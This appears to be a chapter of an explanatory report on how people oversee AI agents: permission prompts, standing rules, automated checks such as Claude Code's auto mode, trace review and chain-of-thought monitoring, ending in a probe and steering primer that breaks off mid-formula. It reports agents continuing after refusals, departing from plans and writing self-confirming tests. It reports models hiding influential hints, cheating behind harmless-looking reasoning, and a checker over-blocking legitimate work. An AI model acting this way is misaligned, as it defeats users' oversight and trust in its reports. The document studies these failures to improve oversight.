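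Checking each action clearly helped in one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct the agent's actions, although most people still missed the error. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental workload.

Newer models write better plans, so users will find fewer flaws to fix but may have more opportunities to spoil a good plan. Editing helps only with errors that the user can notice, and nothing in Ana's plan indicated that the date was wrong.

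## Who should decide on a risky action: the user, a rule or an automated check?

When an agent buys a flight, its language model writes text that requests the payment, and ordinary software carries out the request. Developers can put a decision between the request and its execution in three main ways. A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. A standing rule, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending", decides in advance how to handle a whole class of actions. An automated check is a model or program that allows or blocks each action in the user's place. All three work outside the agent's own model, so they still apply when the agent has lost an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did.

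### From proposal to execution

A permission prompt pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed action, which runs only if she approves it. If she refuses, the agent is told and usually tries something else, which can be unsettling. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, one of whom had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It stopped asking and carried on working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses a command may want the task done another way or not done at all, and she can't specify which with the button.

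Users think in consequences, but tools have technical names, so standing rules need an extra step to connect the two. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent first connects to a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and labels it with consequences such as spending money, sending information, deleting something or reading private data. The program stores these labels and, each time the agent tries to use the tool, looks up the user's rules for them, which can be "allow", "ask" or "never". If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest.

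Suppose Ana lets her agent read private data, wants it to ask before spending, and forbids it to send anything.

| Tool | Consequences | Ana's rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an email | Private data | Allow | Runs |
| Pay an airline | Spend | Ask | Ana decides |
| Book a hotel by sending guest details and a payment | Spend, send | Ask, never | Blocked |

Ana wanted to stop the agent writing to the other wedding guests, but her rule also stops it booking a hotel.

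The labels can also be wrong. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The program also labels each tool rather than each use of it, so a tool that can both move and delete files falls under the deletion rule even when the agent only moves a file.

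Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, works in stages, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. For everything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons before deciding.
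4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the files and web pages the agent has read, so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted text can lead the checking model to approve a risky action. The checking model therefore lacks some facts. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the checking model cannot determine whose job that is.

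Codex confines the agent to a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the internet. Only requests to go beyond those limits need approval, which a second model can give in place of the user. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they accumulate. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting", and another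 said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help much if it shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

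According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they review the prompts carefully, since nearly all the commands may deserve approval. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They are evidently reading the plans, which are in ordinary language and arrive one at a time, although they may reject a plan because they want something else and not because they have spotted a danger.

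Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. For example, a product that treated Ana's sixth approval of the evening as a preference would learn to approve airline payments.

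### Anthropic's test of people against its automated check

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. They worked in a purpose-built environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

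The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though people who click through prompts quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt more often.

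Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers. It therefore has an interest in the outcome, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason. The set-up did favour the check, however, because the check is designed to recognise clearly dangerous commands. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, which makes a high catch rate hard to interpret.

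The company also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

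This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random. People who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or had safer work to do. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flag sessions in which the check blocked something, auto mode would gain many flagged sessions without any harm, which alone would lower its percentage.

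### Yan's test of standing rules

Yan's experiment involved people more like Ana. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions: 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions.

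Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Automated check, then prompt | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
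| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than prompting for every action and 14.5 points less than the automated check. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants in the third group separately and did not assign them randomly, but the results were similar without them.

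The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan cannot explain why this group was so much more willing to approve actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with safety. All three groups reported feeling in control, and the differences between their ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

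Choosing "ask" is reasonable for a category such as spending, where "never" would have blocked the airport ride. It is harder to justify for private information, where "never" would not have blocked any of the day's tasks, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". However, they didn't know in advance what the tasks would require, and people setting up a real agent don't know this either.

Some approvals were reasonable. Every participant with an "ask" rule for sending and publishing let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Other approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the task, Yan had also asked them about examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, a later prompt concerned an overreach action the participant had answered "never" to, and the participant approved it in 24 of those cases.

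### Why the results seem to disagree

When people decided on every action, they stopped 13.6% of the bad ones in Anthropic's experiment and 60% in Yan's. Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command, while Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Post publicly that you're going traveling". The testers saw one dangerous prompt among possibly many harmless ones. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the actions were overreach, so a participant who noticed one had reason to watch for others. Yan's participants also knew that their job was to supervise, whereas the testers thought they were there to code. The two groups also had different backgrounds, and the harms differed in kind, from an unwanted lounge pass to a destructive command. Because the studies differed in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

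The automated checks also had different powers. In Claude Code, the check blocks the action. In Yan's experiment, it could only refer the action to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. Blocking them instead would have stopped all the overreach, but the participant would have lost her ride to the airport. People approved 46% of the overreach referred to them, so Yan's result is no evidence that people recognise overreach better than a model does. It is not strong evidence of the model's accuracy either, because the model classified only 18 scripted actions, once each.

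Automated checks do much worse when the user doesn't state the limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved. Across such tasks, the three checks approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

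For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit that the action broke. A careful person with the same information could not have caught them either, unless she was the user and knew what she had meant. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of which files the agent could touch, specified by owner, environment and component. On the same actions, the checks approved 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test and 8% to 26% with the statement added. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which Ana's would not be.

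A stronger model did not solve the problem. In Claude Code, it appeared to cut wrong approvals from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer whenever the check prompted it to reason, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the check blocked 134, up from 23.

Anthropic's own analysis supports this. Its check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the changes' history. Automated checks seem to be good at detecting dangerous actions but poor at determining whether the user wanted them. Users know what they wanted, but they often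 approve an action before considering whether it matches.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. A user who performs like Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the ten, and reviewing every action would take her almost 14 hours at five seconds per prompt. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous actions would stop about nine.

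The check will also stop some harmless actions. When Anthropic ran an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The false-alarm rate makes a large difference because there are so many harmless actions:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
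| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5% | 849 | about 9 | 1% |
| 0.4% | 40 | about 9 | 18% |

If the software asked the user about every blocked action, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would give her 858 prompts, 99% of them needless. She would soon approve them all unread, including the nine for actions that were actually dangerous. At 0.4%, she would get 49 prompts and should refuse nearly one in five. Claude Code avoids most of these prompts by letting the agent try another approach, so a false alarm usually just means a retry. This makes a moderate rate tolerable, but repeated false alarms still give the user a reason to switch the check off.

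The rate of four false alarms in a thousand comes from everyday work inside one company. Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Claude Code's check blocked 37% of the legitimate actions it evaluated. That figure leaves out actions that never reached the check, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a user with unusual work should expect a higher rate than the company's.

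OpenAI has published an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With the reviewer, the user had to answer three questions instead of 720. But most of the reduction from 10,000 came from the sandbox, which involves no judgement by a model. The count also doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

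### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code users supervised it when approving each action was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. They also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next stop.)

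Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, and advises against laws that would require a person to approve every action. This interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval gives them more time to interrupt. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and can react before the damage is done. It is better suited to programming, where she can test the result and restore an earlier version, than to emailing a customer.

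### The choices that products offer

Few products let users choose how to combine these methods. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance. They also found no way to set any permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

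Some settings did not do what their labels suggested. Even when set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. A session reopened weeks later still had that access.

The proposals from researchers have different gaps. Twelve of the 21 use what Michael and Roesner call deterministic enforcement, in which a user's decision or ordinary code determines whether an action is allowed, without any model's judgement. Twelve make it easy to set permissions, for instance by accepting ordinary language, but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This omission is serious because Yan's participants were bad at predicting what they would want.

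After that review, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Automated checks are therefore reaching people who don't program, although most of the evidence for these checks comes from programming.

### Sorting actions by what they could cost

The most promising arrangement combines all three methods and grades decisions by risk, as Liu and Xu propose, and by how easily the user can undo the action. Routine, reversible actions would run without a prompt, and the user would decide on the few with serious, permanent effects. A fixed rule would forbid actions she never wants, and an automated check would cover the rest. Product developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that everyday low-risk actions should be "frictionless" and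 riskier ones should stop for review. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company.

Letting the user decide on every irreversible action could work, partly because such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible. At that rate, a user would decide on 80 actions in 10,000. But the estimate comes from Claude's own classifications, and half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo more than they can in most of life, so the share would be higher for an AI agent that books travel.

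In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

Labelling an action as irreversible may not be enough to make people stop. In Yan's group that decided on every action, 12 of 34 participants allowed the assistant to delete an old work timesheet, and the same number allowed it to buy 12-dollar travel insurance. The description of the deletion included the word "permanently", but this made no visible difference. Participants were most cautious about a public post, which seven allowed. These numbers are small, however, and the timesheet was imaginary.

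Somebody also has to sort the tools by reversibility. Yan's program mislabelled some of them, and reversibility depends on details that a label doesn't capture. A hotel booking, for example, is easy to cancel only until the deadline. Reading private messages changes nothing in the mailbox, but nobody can undo their disclosure to the agent's provider.

When the stakes are low, an automated check may also approve actions that the user didn't authorise. Codex's check rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. After Yang and colleagues had stated the limits, the check blocked all 46 high-risk actions that it rated as poorly authorised, but approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions with that rating. Its reasons for 15 of those 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Reversibility is a good reason not to interrupt the user, but it doesn't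 show that she authorised the action.

None of these studies compared a system that sorts actions with one that doesn't, so the case for sorting is indirect. It rests on the finding that people's attention runs out and on the rarity of dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems at odds with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if reviewers give these changes far more attention than they would give the fiftieth prompt of a session. Even then, reviewers who are seldom asked may lose the skill to judge.

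For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel, or a chance to undo the action afterwards. The software could also propose turning the user's repeated answers into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person, and adopt it if the user confirms.

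## Can people find an agent's mistakes by reading the record of its work?

A user can undo an agent's mistake only if she notices it. If the agent worked while she was doing something else, she has to rely on the record its interface kept, which researchers call a trace. A trace can contain the agent's plan, the reasoning its model wrote, every action it took, screenshots of the pages it visited, summaries of groups of actions, and a final answer.

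Few people will read the whole record. Ana's agent made eighty page visits, and checking each one might take her longer than booking the trip herself. A summary is quick to read but can hide a mistake in how the agent carried out a step. "Took the date from the wedding email and booked flights to match" accurately summarizes what her agent did, but it gives her no reason to open the email. People also pay less attention as a task goes on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged over time and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

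### What people missed in Magentic-UI

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent, to study whether people can find an agent's mistakes by reading the record of its work. One side of the screen lists the plan, every action and short summaries, and the other shows the live browser and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

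In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended in a wrong result. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

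Participants also knowingly accepted some problems. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Several changed what they wanted after seeing a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve, since no program can apply a standard that the user hasn't settled on yet.

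### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the total covers four visits, and one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington state.

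Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could still open the full trace. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. The flowchart emphasises the procedure, which may be why it did worst. However, each design had its own set of tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The specification also took longest to use, and people went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other designs, partly because a list of requirements didn't show them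 how the agent had proceeded.

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the text and screenshot behind it. A green tick meant that a requirement was met, a yellow question mark that its status was unknown, and a red cross that it was contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

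Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as g, the measure Vaccaro and colleagues used in their meta-analyses, and treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (g = −0.65, negative because the new interface was faster). Across all answers, the new interface saved only 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

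Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18), which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the entire gain.

When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6; g = 0.85). The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

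Twelve people are enough to show what kinds of mistakes readers miss and how they justify missing them, but too few to measure an interface's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for g on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better. The interval for the speed of finding errors includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. The participants also knew more about agents than most users do, and many redid the task themselves in the browser, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life.

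### What faster reading leaves unmeasured

An interface can make a trace quicker to search. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built *AgentGUI* for people who run several agents at once. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk and separates reasoning, tool requests and results in a feed that is easy to skim. Eight people answered questions about two long runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% with the dashboard widened that gap.

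The questions were about things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and participants received guidance on where to look. This tests how well an interface helps someone who already has a question. Ana could probably have found her flight date in seconds, but she had no reason to doubt it. To catch a mistake, a user must first work out what to look up. Participants in the study weren't asked to do this, or to judge whether the agent's results were right.

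### Does the written reasoning reveal why the agent acted?

A model's stated reasoning may not reveal the cause of a mistake. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can affect the result, because the model processes what it has already written when it produces the next word. But the calculation behind each word takes place in the model's activations, and the text need not mention everything that influenced it. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not directly reward them for stating their reasoning completely.

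Researchers plant hints to test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer. They might add to a multiple-choice question that a professor favours answer C, then check whether a model that switches to C mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These measurements are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

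A model's final answer reveals less than its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 such answers and mentioned the hint in none of them. These figures come from a search for words such as "professor", which a model can use without admitting that the hint influenced it. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer without being influenced by the hint.

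Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contained no hints. Models trained to reason at length gave unfaithful reasoning less often than other models, but still did so sometimes.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning, and that most leading models are fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. It also cites an experiment in which models penalised for bad reasoning during training still cheated but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often written steps were necessary for the answer. On school mathematics, the figure was 88% for OpenAI's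 o4-mini and 54% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. An agent needs little reasoning to take a date from an email, so it may not explain why it chose one email over another.

Interpreting the reasoning correctly is a separate problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three AI judges assess analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The panel accepted one analysis that described a memory error that could not occur, but two human reviewers did not. A reader without the reviewers' expertise would probably have accepted it too.

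### What products show of the reasoning

Users of the leading commercial models don't see the raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that developers never get access to Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they have to request it. Anthropic states that summarising prevents misuse and preserves the key ideas. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that Codex stopped displaying even the summaries on 9 July 2026.

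Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but users most need to see the hesitations. If Ana's agent had written "two emails give different dates, I'll use the first" and the summary had said only "found the wedding date", she would have lost her best chance of catching the error.

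### How developers check an agent's work

Professional programmers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways:

- They set limits and wrote standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
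- They worked out a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones.
- They watched the agent while it ran, though rarely.
- They reviewed the result afterwards.

Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so developers may need to watch longer tasks more closely.

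When reviewing results, many developers treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, which were easier to review than the code. This is sensible if the tests cover what matters, as several acknowledged. But some used tests that an agent had written, and an agent that misunderstands a request can write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

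Others treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. But even a good plan, read carefully, doesn't show how the agent carried it out or whether it kept to the plan. Agents departing from their plans was a common complaint in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected.

Developers also skimmed the agent's changes for anything odd, and trusted it more when they knew less about the subject. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

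Some developers reviewed the code thoroughly. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. But an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so developers had to review all of it again after each correction. Dhanorkar and colleagues see developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload. Most people who use agents outside programming have the same problem, and they can't run tests to check the agent's work.

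### Watching the agent live

Users who watch an agent as it works don't have to reconstruct events later. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 tasks on websites built for the study. Each website contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause the recordings, and they skipped ahead if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

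Tang and colleagues' figures show that people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although the paper says supervision helped in 14. With the pre-ticked box, 80% avoided the manipulation when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. With a page that made people think they had to open an account, 25% avoided it when supervising, compared with 40% when working alone. Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people.

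Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With supervisors, at least 91% of attempts at each of those 11 tasks avoided the manipulation. Supervision failed mostly in the five tasks where Operator had left the decision to the user, with 25% to 82% of attempts avoiding the manipulation.

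Supervisors also noticed less manipulation. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, and sometimes missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, for instance by assuming it had picked the cheapest item. Working out what the agent was doing left supervisors with less attention for judging the page.

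### What a useful record would show

These studies suggest that a record should start with the result and what it depends on, and let the user open the detailed steps. It should include requirements, assumptions, things the agent searched for and didn't find, and evidence for the result. For Ana's trip, it might look like this.

| Part of the record | What Ana would see |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements | Total below 900 euros: met. No departure before seven: met. Flights match the wedding date: unclear, because two emails give different dates. |
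| Assumptions | No checked luggage. The hotel should be close to the venue. |
| Searched for and not found | The airline's refund terms. |
| Evidence | The sentence with the date from each email, and the airline's confirmation with the total price. |

The mistakes in the first Magentic-UI study fit these categories. The agent estimated the youth price, which it should have listed as information it had not found, and a screenshot of the cart would have shown that an item was missing. Assumptions need to be listed separately because an agent can make them without appearing to decide anything. When Magentic-UI priced tickets for a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that users lived in Washington state. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed that they did not.

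The evidence that such a record helps is still indirect. The final Magentic-UI interface had most of these features, but people caught no more errors with it. One likely reason is that it relied on the agent's own account of its work. If Ana's agent had overlooked the second email, it would have reported the date as correct, and she would have seen a green tick beside it. A separate program should therefore check each requirement against the emails, web pages and receipts.

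AgentGUI includes an automated manager that works somewhat like this. It breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence in the agent's files and trace that each has been met. In a test with one small model, a single check raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. But the score depended only on whether the agent had produced the required files, so a file with the wrong date in it would still count.

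Even an accurate list of assumptions can be too long to read. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies suggested putting the most important assumptions first. Ana would then see the wedding date before the choice of seat.

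## Can ordinary users read and adjust a model's internal state?

A trace shows what an agent did and wrote, but not its model's activations, which are the numbers the model computed along the way. PatchLens let people explore activations to learn how models work. Other researchers have added activation-based tools to working chatbots, either a display of what the model has inferred about its user or a slider that changes how it answers.

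### Turning activations into a gauge and a slider

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, but experiments have found that many properties correspond to a direction, a particular mix of the numbers that grows as the property gets stronger. This holds better for some properties than for others.

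Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and which has just computed x = (2, 1).

**Reading a property.** A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights θ come from training on examples with known answers, such as conversations labelled with the user's age. If the weights for "over 64" are (1.5, −1), the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. A display could then show "older adult: 88%".

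**Scoring a trait.** A trait vector needs fewer examples. To make one for formality, researchers have the model give formal answers and casual answers, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average for formal − average for casual = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

A new activation's score is its position along this direction:

score = ⟨x, v⟩ ÷ ‖v‖² = (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.6

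In this example, the casual average scores 0 and the formal average scores 1, so 0.6 is slightly closer to formal.

**Steering.** Adding the vector to an activation h makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker:

h ← h + d·v

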